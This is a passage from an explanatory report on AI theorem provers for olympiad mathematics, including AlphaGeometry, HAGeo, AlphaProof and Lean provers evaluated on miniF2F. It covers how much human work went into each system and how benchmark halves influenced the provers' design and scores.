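Duan and colleagues also built a larger test, HAGeo-409, from olympiad problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. Its average rating is 3.47, against 2.85 for IMO-AG-30. These are the results with 2,048 attempts per problem for HAGeo and for random points:

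| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry is at a disadvantage here. The team cut its beam size from 512 to 16 to fit the time limit on this machine, and it still used its own slower engine. The table is good evidence about which complete system to run on a 64-core machine, but much weaker evidence about whether the language model's suggestions beat random ones.

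HAGeo and the random version use the same engine, so the 59-problem gap between them comes from how they choose points. Making four times as many attempts didn't close the gap, as the random version rose from 204 problems solved to 218, while HAGeo rose from 263 to 287. Choosing points well clearly helps a lot, but it's still an open question whether a system has to learn how to do it.

HAGeo's heuristics don't settle that question, because people who knew olympiad geometry wrote them. Duan and colleagues based them on solvers' usual practice of looking for points with several useful properties at once. They also had the 30 problems and AlphaGeometry's published solutions to study for almost two years. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes HAGeo as reaching gold-medal level, like AlphaGeometry2. On IMO-AG-30 this is fair, since the average gold medallist's marks are equivalent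 to 25.9 problems. But HAGeo's designers specified which points tend to be useful, whereas AlphaGeometry's model learned this from random diagrams. This difference matters for anyone who wants a prover with less human guidance, even when the scores are equal.

### What 30 problems can separate

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems, or 83%. Suppose that these are a random sample of the olympiad problems its language can express, and that it would solve a share p of all of them. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, contains every p for which

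|25/30 − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/30).

The interval runs from about 66% to 93%. For HAGeo's 28 problems it is 79% to 98%, and for the 18 that the engine solved with human-designed heuristics it is 42% to 75%. The first interval overlaps both of the others, but those two don't overlap each other.

Comparing intervals wastes some information, because the methods faced the same problems. A better comparison uses only the problems that one method solved and the other didn't. If the two methods were equally good, each of these problems would be like a coin toss. HAGeo solved 28 problems and the version with random points solved 25. Even if HAGeo solved everything that the random version did, they would differ on only three problems, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

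The original result of 25 against 18 is stronger, but not overwhelming. Both systems contain the same engine and so share its 14 successes. The heuristics added four problems and the language model added 11. If the 11 include all four, the systems differ on seven problems, all solved with the language model. Seven tosses of a fair coin would give a result that lopsided about 2% of the time. If the 11 include none of the four, the systems differ on 15 problems, 11 of them solved with the language model, and the probability is about 12%.

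Trinh and colleagues also ran a larger test, on 231 textbook exercises, regional olympiad problems and famous theorems. AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% of them (228), the engine with heuristics 92.2% (213), and Wu's method 75%. AlphaGeometry missed only three, so the heuristics can have solved at most three that it did not. Even in that case, AlphaGeometry would have solved 18 of the 21 problems that only one of the two systems solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability below 0.2%. This test is easier than the olympiad problems, but it gives better evidence that the trained model beats the heuristics.

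It provides little evidence about hard problems, however. *Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engine alone solved 198 of the 231 problems, which leaves only 33 where auxiliary points could make a difference. AlphaGeometry solved 30 of these and the heuristics solved 15.

HAGeo-409 has enough problems to separate HAGeo from random points, with intervals of 60% to 69% and 45% to 55% respectively. These intervals account only for chance in which problems are in the test, not for any tuning to the problems. A larger sample wouldn't remove the effect of such tuning.

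### Holding the engine fixed

Some later systems give cleaner evidence, because their developers compared several sources of points on one engine. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes TongGeometry, which solved all 30 problems on a single consumer computer in at most 38 minutes each. Its engine alone solved 18. Adding a language model that suggests points raised this to 28, and adding a second model that estimates how many steps remain raised it to 30. On a further set of 225 olympiad problems, the same three versions solved 101, 177 and 183. The gain of 76 problems from the suggested points is far too large to be due to chance.

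TongGeometry's training was less independent of human problems than AlphaGeometry's, though. Zhang and colleagues used statistics from 196 olympiad problems to guide a 30-day search on 10,368 processor cores. The search produced 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary points. Of these, 4.1 billion are symmetric, unlike most of AlphaGeometry's theorems. The 225 test problems come from the same 196, presumably with some split into parts. The team reports that none of the test problems appears in the training data, but they helped guide the search that produced it. The large gain shows that the training worked on problems like those that guided it.

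The training record of AlphaGeometry2 may explain why random points do so well. Its engine solved 16 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50 without a language model, and a single search with a fully trained model solved 38. Chervonyi and colleagues report that a model solved 27 after only 250 training steps, so half of the gain came from a tiny part of the training. Probably any reasonable supply of points is enough for many olympiad problems, and a smaller number need a well-trained model or a good heuristic.

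In *Euclid-Omni*, Li and colleagues compared a trained model with general ones, each working with a new geometry engine. The engine alone solved 16 problems from IMO-AG-30 and 207 of 231 easier ones. Two general language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each raised the scores to 17 and 213 by suggesting points. A much smaller model that the team trained on 100,000 synthetic problems raised them to 22 and 223. That model had already learned from mathematical text, so its ability did not come only from synthetic data. However, the two general models had also learned from such text, and they solved fewer problems.

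*Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how training affects a single model's performance. The system, InternGeometry, proposes points and intermediate claims, reads the engine's response, and tries again for up to 200 steps. After training on 7,000 examples based on existing problems, it solved 22 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50. Reinforcement learning on about 6,000 synthetic problems then doubled the score to 44. The score was highest when these problems gradually became harder. With the same amount of training, the system solved 29 using only easy problems and 24 using only hard ones. It solved 38 when the team mixed all the difficulties together.

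The engine and the starting model stayed the same, so the 22 extra problems came from the reinforcement learning. The team tracked the score on the 50 test problems during training, so the figure may be somewhat inflated. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the score doubled.

The scores on IMO-AG-30 line up as follows:

| Engine | No added points | Points from a source not trained on synthetic geometry | Points from a trained model |
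|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 15 (GPT-4), 18 (templates) | 25 |
| TongGeometry | 18 | | 28, or 30 with the second model |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | | 28 in one search, 30 in the full system |
| HAGeo | 15 | 25 (random), 28 (numerical heuristics) | |
| Euclid-Omni | 16 | 17 (GPT-4o or Gemini) | 22 |

Training helped wherever a team tested it, and trained models beat both the old templates and general models that had only been given instructions. But no row includes both random points and a trained model. A direct test would run AlphaGeometry's language model, random points and HAGeo's heuristics on the same fast engine for the same time, preferably on several hundred hard problems. IMO-AG-30 is no longer much use for this, since two systems already solve all of its problems.

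Newer systems may make the question less pressing. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines general language models with algebra in the tradition of Wu's method. The system plans a proof in geometric steps and turns only selected steps into polynomials, which keeps the polynomials manageable. Lean then checks the result. The system has proved 44 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2026, although experts first had to correct 14 of the formal statements. A high score in geometry evidently no longer requires a model trained on random diagrams. But general language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, probably including solutions to many of these problems, so this approach relies on human work much more than AlphaGeometry did.

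## What did people supply to AlphaProof?

AlphaProof works on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, where random diagrams are no help, so its developers got their training problems from people. Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported that the team first trained a Gemini model to translate a million problem statements from English. People had written those problems, as well as the library of theorems that AlphaProof uses, the proofs it first learned from, and the formal versions of the olympiad problems that made it famous. Google DeepMind describes AlphaProof as a system that trains itself, and Axios reported that it learns "without human intervention", but this is true only of the trial and error, in which Lean alone checks whether proofs are correct.

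### Proving theorems as a game

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof treats proving as a game in which a position is what remains to be proved and a move is a Lean tactic. Lean either applies the tactic and displays the new position or rejects it. The prover wins when nothing remains to be proved. Team member Eric Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, that the search runs entirely in Lean, with no English draft of the proof.

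The number of possible moves in Lean is unlimited because a tactic can contain any formula, whereas a Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone. The language model narrows the choice by suggesting tactics that seem promising. A tree search then explores several moves ahead, spending most of its time on the sequences that look best.

Unlike Go, Lean also allows moves that split one goal into several, all of which must be proved. For example, to prove the theorem `swap` from the first section, a prover could use a tactic that splits the goal "Q and P" into two goals, Q and P. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by the AlphaProof researcher Julian Schrittwieser, explains that the search scores each split by the result of its hardest part. Otherwise a split with one easy half and one impossible half might look like progress.

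For each training problem, AlphaProof tries to prove both the statement and its negation. When Lean accepts a proof of either, the moves in that proof become training data for the language model, which should then suggest better moves on harder problems. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaProof went through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad.

It isn't clear how much of the success comes from the tree search. Stanislas Polu, the first author of the 2022 work on expert iteration, wrote on Twitter that he had tried hard to make this kind of search work and had never convinced himself that it beat sampling proofs and retraining. He bet that simple expert iteration would have worked here too. Jason Rute, a regular contributor to the forum, argued that the search is also a training method, and that an earlier system had learned much faster with it than with expert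 iteration. Both methods need a large supply of problems.

### A million problems from people

The million problems yielded 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for the journal Nature. Polu guessed that the extra ones were intermediate goals taken from written solutions, which would have meant that people supplied parts of the proofs as well as the problems. But David Silver, who advised the project, gave a simpler explanation in a talk that Rute summarised on the forum. The team translated each problem in many ways and was willing to keep a translation whether it was true or false.

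AlphaProof can learn even from a mistranslated exercise. Suppose the original says that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every integer n, and the translator makes a common kind of error by treating n as a natural number, the type Lean uses for 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 is 0, and (0 − 1) + 1 is 1 rather than 0. The translated statement is therefore false, although the original was true. AlphaProof can disprove it by setting n to 0, and Lean will confirm the disproof. The model then learns something correct about natural numbers in Lean.

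A false proof would be much more harmful than a false statement, because the model would learn to reason badly. Lean prevents this by checking the proofs. A faulty translation usually does no worse than waste time in training, for example because its conditions contradict each other and make the proof trivial.

The million human-written problems determine which topics AlphaProof practises and roughly how hard its practice problems are, even if a large share of the translations are wrong. A mistranslated olympiad problem about divisibility is usually still about divisibility, and some of the same techniques probably still apply.

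*AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay that draws on a talk by Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, considers whether the team could have used random Lean statements instead of problems written by people. It says that most random statements would probably be trivial, and that a team planning to test its system on competition problems would want similar problems in training anyway. Andy Jiang, who took part in the forum discussion, thought that a prover in the true spirit of AlphaZero would be given only Lean's code and told to prove theorems. AlphaProof instead learns from the range of problems that contest setters have already explored. Jiang guessed that this was easier but would carry over less well to other mathematics, and noted that AlphaGeometry was closer to the spirit of AlphaZero.

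The number theorist Kevin Buzzard had a similar reason for doubting that AlphaProof would soon be useful in research. He argued that olympiad problems can all be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques. If so, a million human problems could cover the whole list many times over. This would help explain why AlphaProof did so well on new olympiad problems, but it would also make those problems a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

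### Mathlib and the Lean experts

Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaProof also started with human proofs, about 100,000 formal ones that mathematicians had written over many years, and then generated 100 million more. They use it as an example of a system that outgrows human data by learning from its own experience.

By that count, people wrote only about one in a thousand of the proofs. But the human proofs came first, and they probably mattered out of proportion to their number. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, the team trained the prover's language model on Mathlib before any reinforcement learning, which taught it roughly how Lean works and which moves are common. A model that suggested tactics at random would almost never have completed a proof, so it would have had very little to learn from.

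This early training uses human proofs as examples, so it is not human guidance as defined here. Mathlib also guides AlphaProof in a way that does fit the definition. AlphaProof states its goals with Mathlib's definitions, and can finish a step by citing one of the library's theorems or calling one of its tactics. Jireh Loreaux, looking through the olympiad proofs on the forum, was impressed by calls to `nlinarith`, a tactic that looks for proofs of inequalities. AlphaProof had worked out which facts to give the tactic, and had used another tactic to prove some of them. AlphaProof chose how to combine the two tactics, but people had written both and decided what they could do.

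The proofs depend on these tools and can stop working when the tools change. In November 2025, Timothy Chow copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into Lean and got an error at a tactic called `field_simp`. Another forum member explained that the tactic had changed substantially. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, told Chow where to find the version of Lean that the team had used.

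Google DeepMind said that AlphaProof would not have been possible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib. It also named nine people who "advised and contributed as Lean experts". Wieser said that one of their jobs was to add comments to the olympiad proofs so that the public could follow them. DeepMind didn't say what else each of them did, or who translated the contest problems.

### A curriculum built around one problem

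When AlphaProof can't solve a contest problem, it trains on variants of that problem. A language model generates many of them, and AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one. It learns from the successes and tries the original again, repeating this until it finds a full solution or the team stops it. The resulting changes to the network apply only to that problem. Hubert suggested in his talk that this extra training was crucial.

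Problem 2 of the 2024 olympiad illustrates how variants might help. The task is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing as n grows. An obvious variant sets a equal to b. Both numbers then equal aⁿ + a, so their greatest common divisor does too, and it keeps growing unless a = 1.

A slightly harder variant sets b = 1, so the two numbers are aⁿ + 1 and a + 1. If n is odd, a + 1 divides aⁿ + 1, and the greatest common divisor is a + 1. If n is even, aⁿ + 1 is 2 more than a multiple of a + 1, so the greatest common divisor is at most 2. The sequence can eventually be constant only if a + 1 is at most 2, which again means a = 1. Solving both variants would give a prover practice with remainders and powers, which it would also need for the full problem.

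This partly solves the difficulty Polu and colleagues described, which is that a prover stuck on a hard theorem has no obvious source of easier ones. But the whole curriculum still depends on the human problem. Every exercise is a variation on a problem that a person proposed and the olympiad's Jury selected, and it is useful only if it helps AlphaProof solve that problem.

Training on a test problem doesn't inflate AlphaProof's score the way contamination usually does, because nobody gives AlphaProof a solution. It has to find every proof it learns from, and success depends only on whether it eventually proves the original statement. The main drawback is the computing time it takes. The result is also weaker evidence of what AlphaProof can do on a problem straight away, because training changes the prover while it works on a hard problem.

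### The 2024 olympiad

The organisers of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad gave DeepMind the six contest problems. AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems, and AlphaGeometry2 attempted the geometry problem.

| Problem | Subject | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Find every real number α for which ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, for every positive integer n | AlphaProof, 7 points |
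| 2 | Number theory | Find every pair a, b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a eventually stops changing | AlphaProof, 7 points |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Prove that a pattern eventually repeats in a sequence whose terms count earlier appearances | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | Prove that two angles add up to 180° | AlphaGeometry2, 7 points |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Find how many attempts guarantee a way across a grid of hidden monsters | Unsolved |
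| 6 | Algebra | Find how many values f(r) + f(−r) can take, if f always satisfies at least one of two given equations | AlphaProof, 7 points |

(The brackets in Problem 1 mean rounding down to a whole number.)

The hand translation took much more work for some problems than for others. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, the team needed over a day just to state Problem 5 in Lean. In that problem, a snail called Turbo tries to cross a grid from top to bottom and returns to the start whenever it meets a monster. The question is how many attempts Turbo needs to be certain of getting across. Human readers understand what a strategy is without a definition, but in Lean the translator has to define it, for example as a function that takes the attempts so far and the monsters already found, and returns the next path to try. The translator also has to define what it means for a strategy to succeed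 against every possible arrangement of monsters.

Joseph Myers, the chair of the problem selection committee, warned that anyone who formalized Problem 5 without also writing a formal solution could easily make a mistake in the statement. He and DeepMind also formalized the problem differently, as Myers liked to break a problem into many smaller definitions, while DeepMind put everything into the conditions of a single theorem. Wieser said that DeepMind had formal statements of both combinatorics problems but had not released them, so outsiders could not check them.

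Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 also required finding an answer before proving it correct. People did not supply these answers. A Gemini model proposed many candidates, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. Some readers suspected otherwise because the published Lean theorems contain the answers, such as the number 2 in Problem 6, but Wieser confirmed that AlphaProof received the statements with the answers left blank.

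The correct answer to Problem 1 is the even integers. "All integers" fails when α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 is not a multiple of 2. "Only zero" fails because α = 2 also works, since 2 + 4 + … + 2n equals n(n + 1), which is a multiple of n. Jiang relayed on the forum that, according to the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the system eliminated many of its candidates through easy counterexamples like these. It then had to find a full proof for one of the remaining candidates.

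The proofs looked very odd to experienced Lean users. Floris van Doorn noticed that the solution to Problem 2 begins with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The entire argument takes place inside the first case, and the second case is trivial. Kim Morrison, another Lean user, thought the strange code showed that AlphaProof had learned more from playing against Lean than from reading human proofs. Silver and Sutton likewise write that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

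However, people had also found the central idea of the same proof, which is to look at remainders on division by ab + 1. For suitable large values of n, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so it must divide their eventual greatest common divisor. For other large values of n, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 has to divide both b + 1 and a + 1, which is possible only if a and b are both 1. *AlphaProof and the IMO* describes the solution as a close match for the nicest of the official ones, apart from the order of the steps. Strange code is therefore clearly weak evidence that the mathematics underneath is strange. AlphaProof may have found the idea independently, since the problem depends on it.

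Problem 6 better supports the claim that AlphaProof works differently. Only five of the 609 contestants solved it. A typical human solution proves general facts about the function f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the two equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. This disappointed the essay's author, who suspected that AlphaProof did best on problems it could grind through. Gowers was more impressed, and said that a non-obvious construction in the results was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time.

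That approach suits the two combinatorics problems less well. AlphaProof made no progress on Problem 5, where the main difficulty is inventing a good strategy. On Problem 3, the team thought it might be close to an intermediate result worth one point and let it run for an extra day, but the extra time produced no result. Myers later wrote complete formal solutions to both. The one for Problem 5 was longer than any earlier olympiad solution in Mathlib's archive, and the one for Problem 3 was longer still. Two problems are too few to show that combinatorics is a general weakness, but the length of these proofs suggests why a search through Lean tactics would struggle.

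Gowers and Myers marked the solutions under the olympiad's own rules. Lean had already checked the logic of AlphaProof's proofs, so the most important thing left to judge was probably whether each formal statement meant the same as the original problem. Myers was well placed to judge this, having written formal statements of every non-geometry problem on the shortlist before the contest. Van Doorn thought a student would get full marks for a proof that began with a pointless induction, because olympiad markers tend to forgive irrelevant steps if the right argument is also there.

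All four solutions earned full marks, so AlphaProof contributed 21 of the 28 points. The team had hoped for one point on Problem 3, which would have been enough for gold.

The comparison with medallists is loose. Contestants get nine hours for the whole exam, whereas AlphaProof took up to three days on a single problem. Buzzard pointed out that the students would also have solved far more with three days per problem. Wieser replied that a real silver medal probably also required being human and under 20.

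Later systems have passed the 2024 score, and DeepMind has since moved on to open research problems. At the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind was already testing a separate Gemini system that worked in ordinary language, without formal translation. A successor, Gemini Deep Think, reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. An OpenAI model did too, and its developers described the work in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. MiniMax's *MaxProof* credits DeepSeek-Math-V2 as the first open-source model to reach that level. MiniMax's M3 model has exceeded the gold threshold on the 2025 international problems and the 2026 United States olympiad.

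## How has miniF2F guided the development of general provers?

AlphaProof's developers could test it on a new olympiad only once a year. Groups that build general Lean provers need a measure they can use at any time, and miniF2F has been the standard one since 2021. Teams have written training exercises to resemble its problems, trained on half of them, used them as examples of good problems, and compared prover designs by how many each could solve.

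### What the benchmark contains

*MiniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) presented its benchmark as a stepping stone to the IMO Grand Challenge. "F2F" stands for "formal-to-formal", because the prover receives a formal statement and must return a formal proof. At the time, most groups tested their provers on theorems from the library of the proof assistant they used, which made it hard to compare results across systems. Zheng and colleagues therefore stated the same problems in two formal languages, Lean and Metamath, and began versions in two more.

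| Source | Problems in each half |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 20 |
| American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) | 15 |
| American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) | 45 |
| MATH, a collection of contest-style exercises in five levels of difficulty | 130 |
| Other school and undergraduate exercises | 34 |

IMO problems make up only 8% of the benchmark, and many of the others are routine. In an AMC problem from 2000, non-zero real numbers a and b satisfy ab = a − b, and contestants choose a possible value of a/b + b/a − ab from five options. In the formal version, the prover has to show that the value is 2. This takes one line of algebra, since a² + b² = (a − b)² + 2ab = (ab)² + 2ab, and dividing by ab gives a/b + b/a = ab + 2.

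A trained person needed about 15 minutes to write each formal statement and half as long to review one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half of the problems.

Zheng and colleagues split the problems randomly into validation and test halves, with the same number from each source and level in each half. They don't explain why they made a validation half, which is usually used to choose between versions of a prover, and they set no rules for its use. They asked researchers only to cite the version of miniF2F they used, and encouraged them to contribute their proofs.

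"MiniF2F: a cross-system benchmark for formal Olympiad-level mathematics" warned that its choice of problems could skew research. Geometry and combinatorics are hard to express in most proof assistants, so miniF2F consists mainly of algebra, number theory and inequalities.

The earliest results on miniF2F favoured Lean. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of language model, GPT-f, in Lean and Metamath, with similar amounts of training. It solved 24.6% of the test problems in Lean with one attempt each, but only 1.3% in Metamath, which has no tactics and requires proofs to spell out every small step. Lean's tactics account for much of the difference, since a simple program that tried tactics from a fixed list, without any neural network, solved 18.0%. The following year, Polu and colleagues, who included all three creators of the benchmark, chose Lean for their prover partly because of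 this advantage on miniF2F.

### Writing exercises to fit the benchmark

Polu and colleagues first trained their prover on Mathlib. Part of this training used proofs the prover had found for Mathlib theorems to teach it to estimate which unfinished goals were worth working on. The share of held-out Mathlib theorems it proved in one attempt rose from 46.7% to 56.3%, but its score on miniF2F's validation half rose only from 28.4% to 28.5%.

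Mathlib consists mostly of general theorems and contains few exercises, so the team added its 327 hand-formalized ones. By the end of expert iteration, the prover trained with these exercises and the generated inequalities solved 47.3% of the validation problems in 64 attempts, while a version trained on Mathlib alone solved 44.1%. On the test half, the scores were 36.6% and 35.2%.

With the extra material, the prover therefore solved about eight more validation problems but only three more test problems. The material didn't help on held-out Mathlib theorems, where the single-attempt score was slightly lower with it (61.7%) than without it (62.6%). The prover never solved 227 of the 327 exercises, so much of the set was probably too hard to be useful.

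### Choosing what the prover should predict

One of the team's design decisions shows how a validation score can influence a prover's design. During a search, the prover has many unfinished goals and must choose which to try next. Its predecessor was trained to predict whether a goal could be proved. Polu and colleagues instead trained the new prover to predict how long the proof would be.

They sorted goals into 11 groups, numbered 0 to 10. Group 0 was for goals the prover had failed to prove, group 1 for proofs of more than 20 steps, and groups 2 to 10 for progressively shorter proofs. For a new goal, the model assigns a probability to each group, and the goal's priority is the probability-weighted average of the group numbers, divided by 10. A goal certain to have a very short proof gets a priority of 1, while a goal with an even chance of a very short proof or none gets 0.5.

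The team trained a version with each kind of prediction and compared them on held-out problems:

| What the prover predicts | Mathlib, 1 attempt | Mathlib, 8 attempts | miniF2F validation, 1 attempt | miniF2F validation, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof | 56.3% | 66.3% | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| Whether a proof exists | 55.6% | 65.9% | 28.3% | 34.7% |

Polu and colleagues cite these results as one reason for predicting length, the other being that it would push the prover towards shorter proofs. The largest difference on miniF2F, 0.8 percentage points, amounts to two problems out of 244, so miniF2F alone could hardly have justified the choice. The miniF2F results did agree with those on Mathlib, and every later version of the prover learned to predict length.

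This kind of influence is easy to miss, even for the people responsible. According to the same paper, held-out Mathlib theorems influenced training only by being used to decide when to stop an early stage. The researchers evidently did not count the comparison in this table, although it helped decide what the prover would learn.

### Training on the validation half

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample et al., 2022) trained a prover at Meta directly on miniF2F's validation problems. The prover searches through Lean tactics much as AlphaProof later did. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the prover estimates the chance of proving each part and multiplies the estimates, so a split with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09. It also learns continuously, and its search gets an updated model every five minutes, whereas Polu and colleagues retrained their model between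 rounds.

In one run, the prover practised on Mathlib and the 327 exercises that Polu and colleagues had written. In another, it practised on the statements in miniF2F's validation half and had to find every proof itself. It proved 58.6% of these problems at least once during training. This figure isn't comparable with a score from 64 attempts, because the prover could try each problem many more times. In the run with exercises, it had tried each one about 250 times after one day.

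The test half gives a fairer comparison. With 64 attempts, the prover trained on validation problems solved 41.0%, and the one trained for a week on exercises solved 40.6%, a difference of one problem. Training on statements matched to the test half by source and difficulty therefore worked about as well as training on textbook exercises, although it used somewhat less computing (1,360 processor-days against 1,620).

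A team that trains on the validation half can no longer use it to compare versions of its prover fairly. Lample and colleagues largely avoided this by running most of their design comparisons in Metamath and on a separate set of equations. They also drew many of the search settings at random from fixed ranges for each attempt, instead of tuning them.

### Validation problems as examples of quality

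By 2024, researchers could formalize far more problems by machine than by hand. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collected 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and competitions, mainly in algebra and number theory. These are also the main subjects of miniF2F, but the overlap may not be due to the benchmark, since the team preferred problems that were easy to state formally.

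Many of the translations were too simple to be useful, so the team had its model rate each one from "poor" to "excellent" and discarded those with the two lowest grades. The team told the model to consider whether a statement would interest the community, for instance because it was deep, innovative or relevant to current research. It also gave the model examples from miniF2F's validation half. Since school contest problems are not current research, the examples may have conveyed what the team wanted better than the written criteria did.

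The team also removed statements with contradictory assumptions, such as z² = −1 for every complex number z, by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from those assumptions. After both filters, 712,073 statements remained.

To test the ratings, Xin and colleagues trained one model on proofs of highly rated statements and another on the same amount of data from poorly rated ones. With 128 attempts per problem, the model trained on highly rated statements solved 48.8% of the validation half and 42.6% of the test half. The other solved 41.4% and 38.1%. The team cites the 4.5-point gap on the test half as evidence that the filter works. It may have already decided to filter before making this comparison, in which case the test problems did not influence its own prover. But any later team that adopts the filter because of this result is relying on the test half.

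DeepSeek-Prover then went through several rounds of translating, proving and retraining, until further improvements became marginal. Xin and colleagues don't specify which score they used to judge this. Over the whole process, the test score rose from 34.0% to 46.3%, but the validation score rose much further, from 38.1% to 59.4%.

The prover of Polu and colleagues also did better on the validation half, by 11 points, whereas GPT-f scored about the same on both halves in 2021. With 244 problems in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than nine points. Choices that happened to suit the validation problems may have contributed to these gaps. But Lample and colleagues' prover had a gap of seven points even when it trained on neither half, so the validation half may contain more problems that a moderately strong prover can solve. DeepSeek-Prover's quality filter is an unlikely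 cause, because both halves contain the same kinds of problem.

The filter may also have influenced other provers, since DeepSeek released the training data. *EvolProver* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used these data and data from STP, a prover that poses some of its own problems, as seeds for new statements. A language model moved theorems into other areas of mathematics or changed their difficulty, and a program rewrote the results in equivalent forms, for example by reordering the hypotheses. Validation problems that helped DeepSeek choose statements in 2024 may therefore have slightly influenced another team's prover a year later, though the rewriting would make this very hard to trace.

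### Scores and attempts

Scores rose quickly in 2025, when several teams trained provers that reason at length before giving a proof. According to Tian and colleagues, such provers typically output more than 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per proof, compared with fewer than 700 for provers that write the proof directly. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores of the main ones alongside its own. It reports scores and attempts but not how each team used the validation half, so those cells are blank in the table below.

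| Prover | Training statements | Use of the validation half | Attempts per problem | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 prover | Mathlib, generated inequalities, 327 exercises | Comparing designs and tracking progress | 64 | 36.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search | Mathlib, the same 327 exercises | Measuring results | 64 | 40.6% |
| HyperTree Proof Search, second run | Mathlib, miniF2F validation problems | Training | 64 | 41.0% |
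| DeepSeek-Prover | Translated problems from the web | Examples for the quality filter | 64 | 46.3% |
| | | | 65,536 | 50.0% |
| EvolProver | Variants of earlier provers' public data | | 32 | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671 billion parameters) | | | 32 | 82.4% |
| | | | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| Kimina-Prover (70 billion) | | | 32 | 84.0% |
| | | | 1,024 | 87.7% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32 billion) | Include generated problems of suitable difficulty | | 32 | 88.1% |
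| | | | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| Pythagoras-Prover (32 billion) | Translated public problems and generated variants | | 32 | 89.8% |
| | | | 2,048 | 93.0% |

The rise since 2022 is far too large to be due to tuning or luck alone, but small differences in this table mean little. The provers were not all tested on the same statements, because Leang and colleagues used a later release of miniF2F that corrects several errors.

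The provers also do very different amounts of work per attempt. For Polu and colleagues, one attempt was a search that could expand 512 goals and try eight tactics on each, so 64 attempts allowed up to 262,144 tactics. One attempt by DeepSeek-Prover is a complete proof written without feedback from Lean.

Goedel-Prover-V2 can also correct a failed proof, which makes an attempt more expensive. A language model refers back to all the earlier text each time it writes a token. Leang and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of writing a tokens after an input of m tokens as

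ma + a(a + 1)/2.

On the harder problems of PutnamBench, a fresh attempt by Pythagoras-Prover had an input of about 285 tokens and an output of about 18,700, and used 181 million units of compute. An attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 had three rounds, with longer inputs in the later ones, and used about 1,060 million units in total, almost six times as much. Comparing the two at an equal number of attempts would favour Goedel-Prover-V2, which corrects itself, because each of its attempts uses more compute.

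Test problems can also influence research before anyone chooses between versions. *Compile to Compress* studied the error messages that Lean gave for a Kimina prover's failed proofs on the miniF2F test half and PutnamBench. On miniF2F, three messages accounted for 52% of the errors. The most common meant that a tactic for linear inequalities had failed. This concentration encouraged the paper's approach of training provers to repair proofs in response to error messages. The approach is sensible and probably useful well beyond miniF2F, but it came partly from looking at failures on the test half.

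### A benchmark that most strong provers solve

In June 2026, Leang and colleagues examined which test problems still separated four strong provers (two sizes of their own and two of Goedel-Prover-V2). All four solved the same 203 of the 244 problems (83.2%), none solved another 22, and only some solved the remaining 19.

The results imply that AMC problems separate the provers better than IMO problems do. Of the 19 problems on which the four provers disagreed, eight come from the AMC and only two from the IMO. Either all four provers or none of them solved most of the IMO problems, which make up half of the 22 that none solved.

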